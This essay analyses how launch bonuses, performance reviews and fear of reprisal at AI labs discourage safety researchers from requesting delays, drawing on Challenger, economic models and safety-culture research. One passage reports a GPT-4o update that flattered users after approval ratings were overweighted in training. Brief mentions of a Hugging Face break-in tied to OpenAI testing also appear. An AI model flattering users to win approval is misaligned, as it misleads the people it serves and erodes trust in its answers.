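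Fear of losing more staff may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, among others. Freedman doesn't work at OpenAI, so this is an informed guess. If he is right, safety staff had more influence by threatening to leave than by writing memos.

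The strongest case of an internal objection stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped after its researchers raised concerns. Bad publicity may have contributed to the decision, which came in the same week as the Times article and two months after the Hugging Face disclosure. A lab probably listens to its researchers more carefully just after a public disaster, but it is hard to know how long that lasts.

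In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Then on 30 November, it announced its own six-week delay. Amodei attributed the delay to weak misuse classifiers. That sounds like a problem the company's testers would have found, but he didn't say who first raised it or whether anyone had asked for a longer delay.

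### The Challenger launch

The best-documented case of managers overruling a safety objection comes from spaceflight. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the forecast was for an exceptionally cold night. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each booster, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal them in time. The worst leakage of hot gas past the seals had occurred on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, and Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature.

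NASA's managers were unhappy with this, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They also pointed out, reasonably, that gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day too, at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favour of launching, without giving the engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

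Boisjoly later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that night that the boosters were unsafe, when normally the company had to show that they were safe to fly.

Suppose a fair-minded person looking at the evidence that evening would have put the chance of a seal failing at 20%. People who agreed on that estimate could still reach opposite decisions, depending on which side had to prove its case. A 20% chance is far from proof that the launch would fail, so the shuttle flies if the objectors have to prove danger. But the risk is much too high for a crewed launch, so if the managers have to prove safety, the shuttle waits for warmer weather.

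The burden of proof also determines how a shortage of testing time affects a release. An evaluator with three working days can seldom prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Cutting the testing time therefore makes a launch more likely if the lab launches unless someone proves danger, but makes a delay more likely if someone must first show that the model is safe enough. Under the second rule, managers have a good reason to give testers longer.

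OpenAI's written policy puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. Its advisory group has to be confident that the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends a release, and OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold just because it couldn't rule this out. It did the same with Astra. The executives who answered the two employees seem to have applied the opposite rule, since the tests were to continue on schedule unless someone gave them a strong enough reason to slow down.

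The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and must stay more protective than the rival. A researcher who wants a delay may then have to win an argument about the rival's model as well as her own company's.

Challenger is an imperfect comparison. Boisjoly could name the part that might fail and the conditions that made it dangerous, and the weather was going to improve. An AI researcher often has a vaguer worry and can't say when more testing would settle it. The usual account, in which managers bullied the engineers, may also be too simple. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that NASA and Thiokol, engineers included, had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings because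 shuttles kept coming home safely. If she is right, stop authority would have saved the crew that night, but it wouldn't have ended the habit of accepting damage that put them at risk.

The top NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead also hadn't heard about Thiokol's objection. An organisation can put a good person in charge of stopping a launch and still fail to tell them the reasons to stop it.

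### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

Neither McDonald nor Boisjoly lost his job for objecting on the night. McDonald spoke up uninvited at a closed commission hearing in February 1986 because he thought a NASA manager had given an incomplete account of the meeting. After both men had told the commission what happened, Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility and kept Boisjoly away from NASA while the company redesigned the joint.

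Members of the commission criticised Thiokol for this, and a congressman proposed barring it from NASA contracts. The company then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the boosters, and he stayed until he retired in 2001. Boisjoly fared much worse. He went on sick leave in 1986 with post-traumatic stress and never returned to his job, and he said that colleagues had shunned him. He sued Thiokol and lost, then began a new career lecturing on engineering ethics.

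Both men had been publicly proved right, but that didn't protect them. Pressure from people who could hurt Thiokol's business seems to have saved McDonald's career. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about its dismissals had no comparable power over the company.

The order of events also helps show what the engineers were penalized for. Thiokol's managers overruled them in January and kept working with them. The company treated the engineers worse only after they told outsiders they had been overruled. A lab might similarly tolerate many internal objections but react badly to the first one that reaches a regulator or an outside evaluator.

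### How an objector becomes an obstacle

Being overruled can also damage a researcher's career without any testimony or scandal. A researcher might ask for two more weeks before a launch because she sees a 10% chance of serious harm. Her manager releases the model anyway, and nothing bad happens. The same thing happens with the next four models. Her colleagues now remember five false alarms, even though there was a 59% chance that all five launches would go fine if her estimates were exactly right.

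Her manager then has a sixth launch to plan. He gives the evaluation to somebody else, who is competent and easier to work with, and leaves her out of the planning meeting because the last one overran. Because she has fewer projects, she gets less computing power and has less to show at the end of the year. This is a career penalty, even though he may like her and never intend to punish her.

If the sixth model does cause harm, that might not help her either. Her old emails become evidence that the company knew about the risk and that her bosses were wrong to ignore it. Those managers may not want her in the room while they decide what to tell the public, and lawyers may prefer that nobody discuss the matter with her.

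A manager can have good reasons to reassign an objector. Some people judge risk poorly, and some keep fighting a decision long after everyone has heard their case. Many companies expect employees to argue before a decision and then help carry it out. That is sensible for most decisions, but it works badly when employees must sign a statement that a model is safe. McDonald refused to sign, and a lab could let its evaluators do the same and record their reasons.

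Such a record would make it easier to judge both the researcher and her manager. If she wrote down a 10% chance of disaster before each of five launches, and all five were safe, that is no reason to think less of her. It would be if she had predicted near-certain disaster each time. OpenAI has committed to documenting relevant reports to its advisory group and the group's reasoning, but that may not help when a manager rejects an objection before it reaches the group.

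Several proposals would give researchers the authority to stop a release. This would address the problem of safety staff being overruled, but it could make resentment of them worse. Stopping a launch costs the whole company weeks of revenue, and everyone knows who did it, whereas an adviser's objection only leads to an argument with her manager. If that manager still decides on her next promotion, a researcher with stop authority may be very reluctant to use it at all.

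## Why performance reviews and pay can undervalue prevention

A researcher can lose money and standing by asking for a delay even if her manager likes her and wants safe models. Managers reward what they can see, and a delay's drawbacks are much easier to see than its benefits. If she holds up a launch for two weeks, everyone knows the new date and whose idea it was. If the delay prevents an accident, nobody finds out, because the launch goes well, as most launches would have without a delay.

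### Why nobody notices a prevented accident

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is a well-known article on why firms so rarely keep up the maintenance, training and other work that would make them more productive later. Its title came from an engineer at a car company. Over about a decade, Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors, chemicals and oil.

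Their answer is largely about timing. A supervisor who skips maintenance gets more output that week, while the machines wear out slowly. By the time output falls, nobody connects it with a decision made months earlier. Managers then press people to work harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

Managers can draw the wrong lesson when workers meet targets by skipping preventive work. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each worker and increases the pressure. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. Managers at a lab that cuts its testing from four weeks to one could similarly conclude, if the launch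 goes well, that the other three weeks were unnecessary, even if those weeks were the most likely to reveal a rare fault.

Promotions make the habit harder to break. The firms tended to reward people who rescued failing projects, and those people gradually filled the senior jobs and favoured others like themselves. One project leader said of this culture, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." Engineers learned to hide faults. At one firm they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone concealed their own defects and hoped someone else's would come out first. Repenning and Sterman say that talented and dedicated managers fall into the same trap, and they don't blame bad managers for any of this.

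Neglected factory machines break down fairly often, so a careful manager could eventually learn from the records. Managers at frontier AI labs have even less to learn from, because the accidents they worry about may never have happened before. But labs employ safety staff specifically to find faults, so colleagues should at least expect some bad news from them.

### A model of a worker with two tasks

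Economists have modeled this problem formally. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

The same model can describe a researcher at a lab. She divides her effort between getting a model launched, t₁, and making it safe, t₂. Her effort is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the lab and costs her C(t₁, t₂) in fatigue and lost free time. The lab can't observe effort directly. It has a measure of her launch work,

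x = t₁ + ε,

where ε is random noise with variance σ², but no measure at all of her safety work. It pays her

w = αx + β,

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. To her, this arrangement is worth

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

The last term is there because part of her bonus depends on luck, and r is how much she dislikes that risk.

A researcher who earns a bonus for launches but not for safety work keeps working on launches until the extra bonus no longer justifies the extra effort. She stops doing safety work when it becomes a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, which is why she does any safety work at all. But the more time she spends on launches, the less safety work she does before reaching that point.

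Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Measure effort in hours per week and let her costs be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 30(t₁ + t₂).

She then chooses t₁ = 20 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 20 − 2α/3. With no bonus, she spends 20 hours on each task. At a bonus rate of 15, she spends 40 hours on launches and 10 on safety, and at 30 she spends 60 hours on launches and none on safety. The lab's only measure has tripled and her total hours have risen from 40 to 60, so her manager could easily conclude that the bonus is a great success.

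In that example the tasks compete only partly. If instead she cares only about her total hours, even a tiny bonus for launches eliminates safety work, because each hour she moves from safety to launches earns her α without adding to her total.

The best bonus rate for the lab, provided she still does some of both tasks, is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the lab of a little more launch work and a little more safety work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes tiring, and C₁₂ shows how much each makes the other more tiring. The top line shows that a bonus brings in launch work worth B₁ but drives out some safety work. In the invented example C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, so every extra hour of launch work displaces half an hour of safety work. If an hour of safety work is worth more than two hours of launch work, the lab shouldn't pay a launch bonus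 at all, even if it can measure launch work perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat salary is best when each hour spent on one task is taken from the other and the project is worthless without the unmeasured task. On a flat salary, the worker is happy to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the employer asks. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely include incentives for finishing on time in renovation contracts, although delays are common and very disruptive. A builder hurrying to meet a deadline may stop paying attention to detail.

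They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger bonuses for the first. At a lab, that would roughly mean a separate safety team on flat salaries. But safety staff often need product engineers' time, and those engineers would get a bonus for launching but not for helping.

The model assumes that the lab wants safety and is trying to pay for it sensibly. If its leaders don't care about safety, a large launch bonus isn't a mistake from their point of view. α should include everything that rises with launches, not just the cash bonus, because a flat salary does little good if promotions, equity and computing power still go to whoever launches most.

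### When asking for a delay pays

In a hypothetical case, a researcher is deciding whether to ask her lab to delay a launch. The delay would cost the lab $4 million and cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 5% to 2%. That reduction is worth 3% of $200 million, or $6 million, so the lab would gain $2 million on average and should want her to ask.

If she asks, she will miss a launch target and lose $20,000 in bonus pay. If she keeps quiet and the accident happens, she has a 10% chance of being blamed, which would cost her $100,000. Asking therefore saves her 3% × 10% × $100,000, or $300, in expected blame. The request earns her employer $2 million but leaves her $19,700 worse off, and this could happen even if her manager simply applied the bonus scheme correctly.

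The lab gains from any delay that cuts the risk of an accident by more than two percentage points. For the researcher to gain, the cut would have to be more than 200 percentage points, which is impossible. Better evidence of danger therefore can't make speaking up pay for her, but different consequences can:

| Change to the example | Cost to her of asking | Expected blame avoided | Her net gain or loss |
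|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $300 | −$19,700 |
| The delay cuts the risk from 50% to 2% | $20,000 | $4,800 | −$15,200 |
| Blame is certain | $20,000 | $3,000 | −$17,000 |
| Blame is certain and costs her $1 million | $20,000 | $30,000 | +$10,000 |
| Asking costs her only $200 | $200 | $300 | +$100 |

Employers can get researchers to request delays by making blame for a harmful release certain and ruinous, but this would also encourage people to demand delays just to protect themselves. Reducing the career penalty for requesting a delay works with much smaller sums of money.

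People also care about more than money. If she values the lab's $2 million gain at one cent on the dollar, it is worth $20,000 to her and she will ask. This may be why many people raise concerns anyway, but a lab that relies on it penalizes its most conscientious staff for doing their jobs well.

Her manager can't easily correct the problem by looking at results. Out of 100 such launches, about 95 would go fine without the delay, two go wrong despite it, and the delay prevents accidents in the other three. The manager sees two accidents and $400 million in delay costs. To have a good chance of detecting the benefit statistically, the lab would need records of nearly 600 launches with the delay and as many without it.

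### Does owning shares help?

The example leaves out equity, which exposes staff to some of the cost of an accident, but equity makes very little difference for an accident of this size. A researcher with $10 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion owns 0.002% of it, so her part of the $2 million gain is $40. She would need to own about 1% of the company to make up for her lost bonus.

A much bigger accident could change her mind. If it would cut the share price by 20%, she stands to lose $2 million, so reducing the risk by three percentage points is worth $60,000 to her, three times the bonus. Equity can therefore give staff a financial reason to speak up about dangers to the company itself.

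But the delay may also lower the share price. If investors cut it by 1% because a rival will now launch first, she loses $100,000, which outweighs the $60,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many owners and managers of AI start-ups, the most obvious threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, because large liability losses are rare and uncertain. If that is right, equity could easily make staff less cautious.

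Equity also doesn't reflect harm that the company never pays for. If a company worth $500 billion does $1 trillion of damage, its equity can lose at most $500 billion in value.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who owns her equipment is careful with it, perhaps too careful, so she needs stronger rewards for output to balance this. They point to fast-food restaurants, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically get no explicit incentive pay. But a franchise owner bears most of the loss if the restaurant declines, whereas a researcher who owns company stock shares the loss with thousands of other shareholders.

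### What staff have said about reviews and risk

The main interview studies of people doing this kind of work date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly concern fairness and ethics in ordinary tech products, not the release of frontier models. Still, they suggest that the problem occurs in practice.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Most said that one of their biggest difficulties was the lack of metrics for the effect of their work. Their employers most often judged them on work that brought in revenue, and some had to describe what they did in terms of clicks or new users. Eleven of the 26 did responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers "had trouble figuring out how to put this work" into their performance reviews. Some risked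 their career progress to investigate bias in models about to go live. A few organisations did reward such work.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and other events in 2022. Interviewees generally found their colleagues friendly, but met resistance when a recommendation might delay a launch. One interviewee, a doctoral student called James in the study, had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find concrete evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harm unaddressed than by slowing its product down, but he never saw anyone succeed in doing this.

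James also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. That is bad for anyone who does preventive work, since a manager who arrives after a problem has gone away may not know it existed.

Ali and colleagues conclude that the companies left individuals to carry the risk. Promotions depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, and one interviewee, Sam, said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another, Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that he would have to tell teams to cancel launches and would have no protection if they took it badly. Many participants thought people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru. Some of the resentment seems avoidable. Gabriel, a philosopher by training, thought teams would be much less angry if ethics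 staff became involved before their suggestions meant redoing finished work.

Neither study compares the ratings, pay or promotions of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who didn't, so they can't prove that there was a penalty or show how large it was. The samples may also be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

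Whether people act on a concern also depends on how much losing their job would hurt them. Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected 115 survey responses from software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power* (2023). Savings and a lack of dependants made it easier to object, while debts, families and work visas made it harder. One engineer warned that rounding off location data would wrongly deny some people insurance. His manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another refused to rush out an update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The company reconsidered. The engineers volunteered for the study, and Widder and colleagues say their results can't show how common such experiences are.

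Safety researchers can earn a lot and still worry about a bonus, because savings make people freer but money they haven't received yet makes them less free. A researcher with $3 million in savings can more easily risk conflict with an employer than a colleague with the same salary and $3 million in unvested shares. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, makes a similar point in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), saying that on seven-figure pay you will "turn your head to a lot of things", though this is only one businessman's opinion. The same article reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers in which 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, but it doesn't show that pay was the reason.

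More recent evidence on frontier labs is thinner. Concern about unreleased models is common, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet because they feared for their reputations, but that group is much broader than safety staff at frontier labs.

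Some evidence, however, suggests that talking about danger in general doesn't hurt researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier labs regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and that their superiors encourage this. But these discussions don't delay a launch, so they are a weak test of how managers would treat someone who did. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about how they raise concerns, and plans to publish a report. The most useful question would be what happened to people's ratings and promotions after they objected.

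### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o although some testers felt that something was off. The release shows how good metrics can outweigh a tester's judgement. The update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

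OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's decision to launch the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It began to withdraw the update on Monday, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

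Something similar had happened in training, when OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This looks a lot like the two-task problem, with an AI model in place of the worker. OpenAI put more weight on approval, which it could easily measure, and got less of a quality it wasn't measuring.

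There is no sign that OpenAI penalized the testers. But their concern was publicly confirmed only because the company released the update. If it had held the update back, its records would have shown that a feeling among testers had delayed a version that users liked. The fault also appeared unusually quickly. If it had taken a year, the testers would have had at least one performance review before anyone knew they were right.

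OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. That should give testers more influence, but the announcement did not cover how the company rates or pays people who ask for a delay.

### When the researcher is wrong

Testers often feel that something is off, and much of the time they are probably mistaken. A lab that delayed a launch whenever this happened would waste a lot of money, and one that paid a bonus for each request to delay would get too many requests.

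Suppose, using invented numbers, that only one request in three is like the earlier example and gains the lab $2 million. Each of the other two cuts the risk of an accident by half a percentage point, which is worth $1 million. Each delay costs $4 million, so the lab loses $3 million on each of these two requests. If it grants all three, it loses $4 million overall.

However, the lab doesn't have to grant every request. If checking each one takes $100,000 of staff time and reliably identifies the good one, the lab spends $300,000 and gains $2 million. It should want to hear all three, even though two are mistaken. Real checks will be less reliable, but the lab would still come out ahead if they missed half the good requests, as long as they rejected all the bad ones.

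Cutting a researcher's bonus by $20,000 for requesting a delay is a poor way to discourage unwarranted requests, because she loses the money whether she is right or wrong. The people who still ask will tend to be the most stubborn or the richest, and they won't necessarily have the best evidence. Paying people only for avoiding accidents would be no better, because a model that is never released can't harm customers, so they would be rewarded for blocking every release.

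## Do career penalties damage safety culture?

Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies largely about the colleagues they had left behind. They argue that safety staff must be able to raise risks and work with outside experts without fear, and that this freedom is "itself an essential safety mechanism". If they are right, a career penalty can do harm well beyond the person penalized. This idea predates AI companies, and most of the evidence for it comes from hospitals, aviation, nuclear power and ordinary workplaces.

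### What safety culture means

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People soon used it to mean different things, so the group defined it in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. Safety culture is the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The agency's 2016 definition, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), no longer mentions nuclear plants, so it applies to an AI lab without changes.

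The group expected every company to reply "But this is what we do already", so it also listed outward signs to look for. Several concern careers. A plant shouldn't base incentives on output alone, and it should consider people's attitudes to safety when hiring and promoting. Safety should also override project schedules if necessary. A lab that lowers a researcher's rating for a well-founded delay fails these tests, however good its safety framework is.

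A safety culture also depends on judgment that a checklist can't supply. The IAEA group wrote that good practices are insufficient "if applied mechanically". Testers used that kind of judgment when they felt that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into several parts in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), and two of them matter most here. In a reporting culture, people willingly report errors and near misses, including their own. In a just culture, they trust the organisation to treat them fairly when they do, and they know where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Reason thought that a small share of unsafe acts deserve punishment, and that staff lose faith in a system that ignores those acts. The nuclear group similarly accepted discipline for gross negligence, but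 not in a form that encourages people to hide their errors.

Most writing on just culture is about people who report their own mistakes, whereas a researcher who asks for a delay is usually criticising somebody else's plan. Wang's case is closer to self-reporting. By her account, she opened an executive's email by accident, reported it within minutes and then lost her job. If that is the whole story, OpenAI's staff have learned to hide similar mistakes. But the company told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

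Psychological safety is a narrower idea than safety culture. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, defined it in 1999 as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. A team can have high psychological safety and a terrible safety culture if its members openly tell each other that testing is a waste of time. A researcher may also trust her own team completely but still fear a security department she has never met.

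### The argument

The case against career penalties can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The staff who work closest to the models see hazards first.
2. Career penalties, or the belief that they happen, make staff less likely to report hazards.
3. When staff report fewer hazards, the lab corrects fewer of them.
4. Uncorrected hazards make accidents more likely.

Conclusion: career penalties make accidents more likely.

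A chilling effect doesn't require a real penalty, because people stay silent based on what they think happened to others. If OpenAI had excellent reasons for firing the three researchers but their colleagues don't believe it, the colleagues will be just as quiet. A company that gives only a vague reason makes this worse, even if it has good legal grounds for being vague, because staff who don't know what they could be fired for will avoid anything that might qualify.

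People who warn about retaliation can also spread the fear they describe. According to Forlini, Wang wrote that the message to OpenAI's staff was to avoid raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups, or "you could be next". Wang wanted employees to take a stand, but a junior researcher who reads her post may well decide to stay quiet.

### Do insiders see the hazards first?

Labs often have to rely on their own safety staff to find risks before a launch, because only staff and a few outside testers can use the model, and the lab decides what the testers see. Korbak and his co-authors write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else".

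The Hugging Face incident is an awkward example for them. An internal OpenAI team noticed warning signs in late May, but it was Hugging Face that detected and contained the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that Hugging Face did so days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own testing. Because there are so many users, they can also find faults that staff have missed. So the premise is strongest for unreleased models whose effects stay inside the company, and weaker once a model can reach the outside world.

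The effect of fear also depends on how many people can see a hazard. Suppose five people notice the same fault and each independently has an 80% chance of reporting it. The chance that all five stay silent is about 0.03%. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 50%, the chance that all five stay silent rises to only about 3%. But if just one evaluator can see the fault, the same fear raises the chance of silence from 20% to 50%.

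Safety teams are small and specialised, so many of their findings are probably of the second kind. The five people in the example also wouldn't really decide independently, because the same dismissal may frighten all of them and each may wait for somebody else to speak.

### Does fear reduce reporting?

Edmondson's best-known evidence comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which examined drug errors in eight units at two hospitals over six months. The better-led units had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected them to make fewer errors. The rates differed about tenfold between units.

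One explanation was that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes. To check this, a research assistant who didn't know the error rates or the survey results observed the units and interviewed staff. The units he judged most open tended to be those with the most detected errors. In the others, nurses described being blamed for mistakes and keeping quiet about them.

The study covered only eight units, and nobody could measure how many errors the nurses really made, so some of the better-led units may actually have made more. Nurses also give thousands of doses, while a lab releases a major model every few weeks at most, so a lab has far fewer chances to notice that staff have stopped reporting problems. The study is still a good reason to distrust simple counts of reported problems. If staff at a lab never object to a launch, the models may be excellent, or the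 staff may be too afraid to object. OpenAI's many public disputes also don't prove that its culture is worse than a quieter rival's.

Reporting rose more sharply in Danish air traffic control. Controllers there had reported few close calls, partly because a report could lead to punishment and end up in the newspapers. In 2001 Denmark changed the law to make reporting compulsory and confidential, and to protect controllers from punishment for most of what they reported. The air traffic control provider, Naviair, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 a year.

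Fear can't account for all of that enormous increase. The new rules penalized controllers for failing to report, which alone would have raised the number, and many of the extra reports were presumably minor. Controllers also know fairly well when two aircraft are too close. AI researchers have no equally clear standard for a model that seems slightly deceptive, so they can more easily persuade themselves that there is nothing to report.

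The usual source on what happens to people who speak up is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the main financial regulator did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result.

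The 82% figure doesn't apply to everyone who raises a concern, because it comes from the accounts of at most a couple of dozen employees who exposed frauds big enough to become public scandals. Someone who quietly tells a manager that an evaluation needs another week is in a very different position. The study also doesn't show how many people saw these cases and decided to say nothing.

Fraud cases suggest that consequences affect who comes forward. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where those who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain if people speak up purely from conscience. A researcher who delays a risky model has no such reward to offset the career penalty.

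### Does less reporting lead to more accidents?

Some of the best evidence comes from changes in US state law, because it covers accidents as well as reports of problems. American employers can generally fire people for any reason, but over several decades many states banned them from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially in states that did this. It estimates that the spread of these protections explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

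A fall in deaths is much more persuasive than a rise in paperwork, but the protections may have worked partly through compensation claims. If workers can claim safely, dangerous employers have to pay for more injuries and so have a reason to prevent them, even if nobody reports a hazard in advance. This financial incentive would be weaker for AI labs, because an AI accident may hurt people who have no claim on the lab and don't know that its model was responsible.

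*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and colleagues, studies a broader kind of speech protection, state laws that help people defeat lawsuits meant to silence them. It compares workplaces of the same company in states with and without such laws. Injuries fell where the laws applied, and fell more under stronger laws. The effect was also larger in industries where workers change jobs easily, which may be relevant to AI because researchers who can leave are probably better able to use a right to speak. However, the laws also protect critics outside a company, so the results aren't only about employees.

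A case from nuclear power is closer to a delayed release. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer, objected that the Millstone plant in Connecticut was moving hot fuel into its cooling pool sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. The shortcut saved about two weeks at each refuelling. Galatis said that colleagues and managers harassed him. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant's owner to bring in outsiders to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. All three reactors had already shut down amid wider safety problems, and none restarted until 1998.

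At the Millstone nuclear plant, an experienced regulator considered fear of reprisal dangerous enough to intervene. The plant had no meltdown, so the case can't prove that such fear causes accidents. No regulator currently has the power to intervene in the same way at a frontier AI lab whose evaluators fear reprisal.

Even if fear reduces reports, the damage depends on what the lab does with the reports it gets. Suppose staff notice 100 serious faults a year and report 80 of them, but report only 50 after a colleague is dismissed. If the lab fixes nine in ten reported faults, the number left unfixed rises from 28 to 55. If it fixes only half, the number rises from 60 to 75. Career penalties therefore do the most harm at a lab that otherwise acts on most warnings. At a lab that ignores most warnings, protecting the people who give them will help much less than supporters hope. The two OpenAI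 employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident say that nothing changed.

A lab's culture can also be bad for reasons unrelated to penalties. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned after three and a half years and called the company's culture "broken" in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI learns by trial and error, which he says guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models become more capable. He wants something more like nuclear standards, according to KPRC AM 950's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A company could rely on trial and error without penalizing anyone who objects. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

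### Evidence of fear at AI companies

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, is the clearest early sign that AI company employees fear retaliation for raising concerns. Thirteen people signed it, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, and that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

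Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of any lab to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This is direct evidence that a few people at OpenAI thought it unsafe to criticise the company openly. The letter came weeks after the news that OpenAI had threatened departing staff's equity, so their fear had some basis. But four people are too few to show how widespread the fear was, and employees who felt safe had little reason to sign a letter about retaliation.

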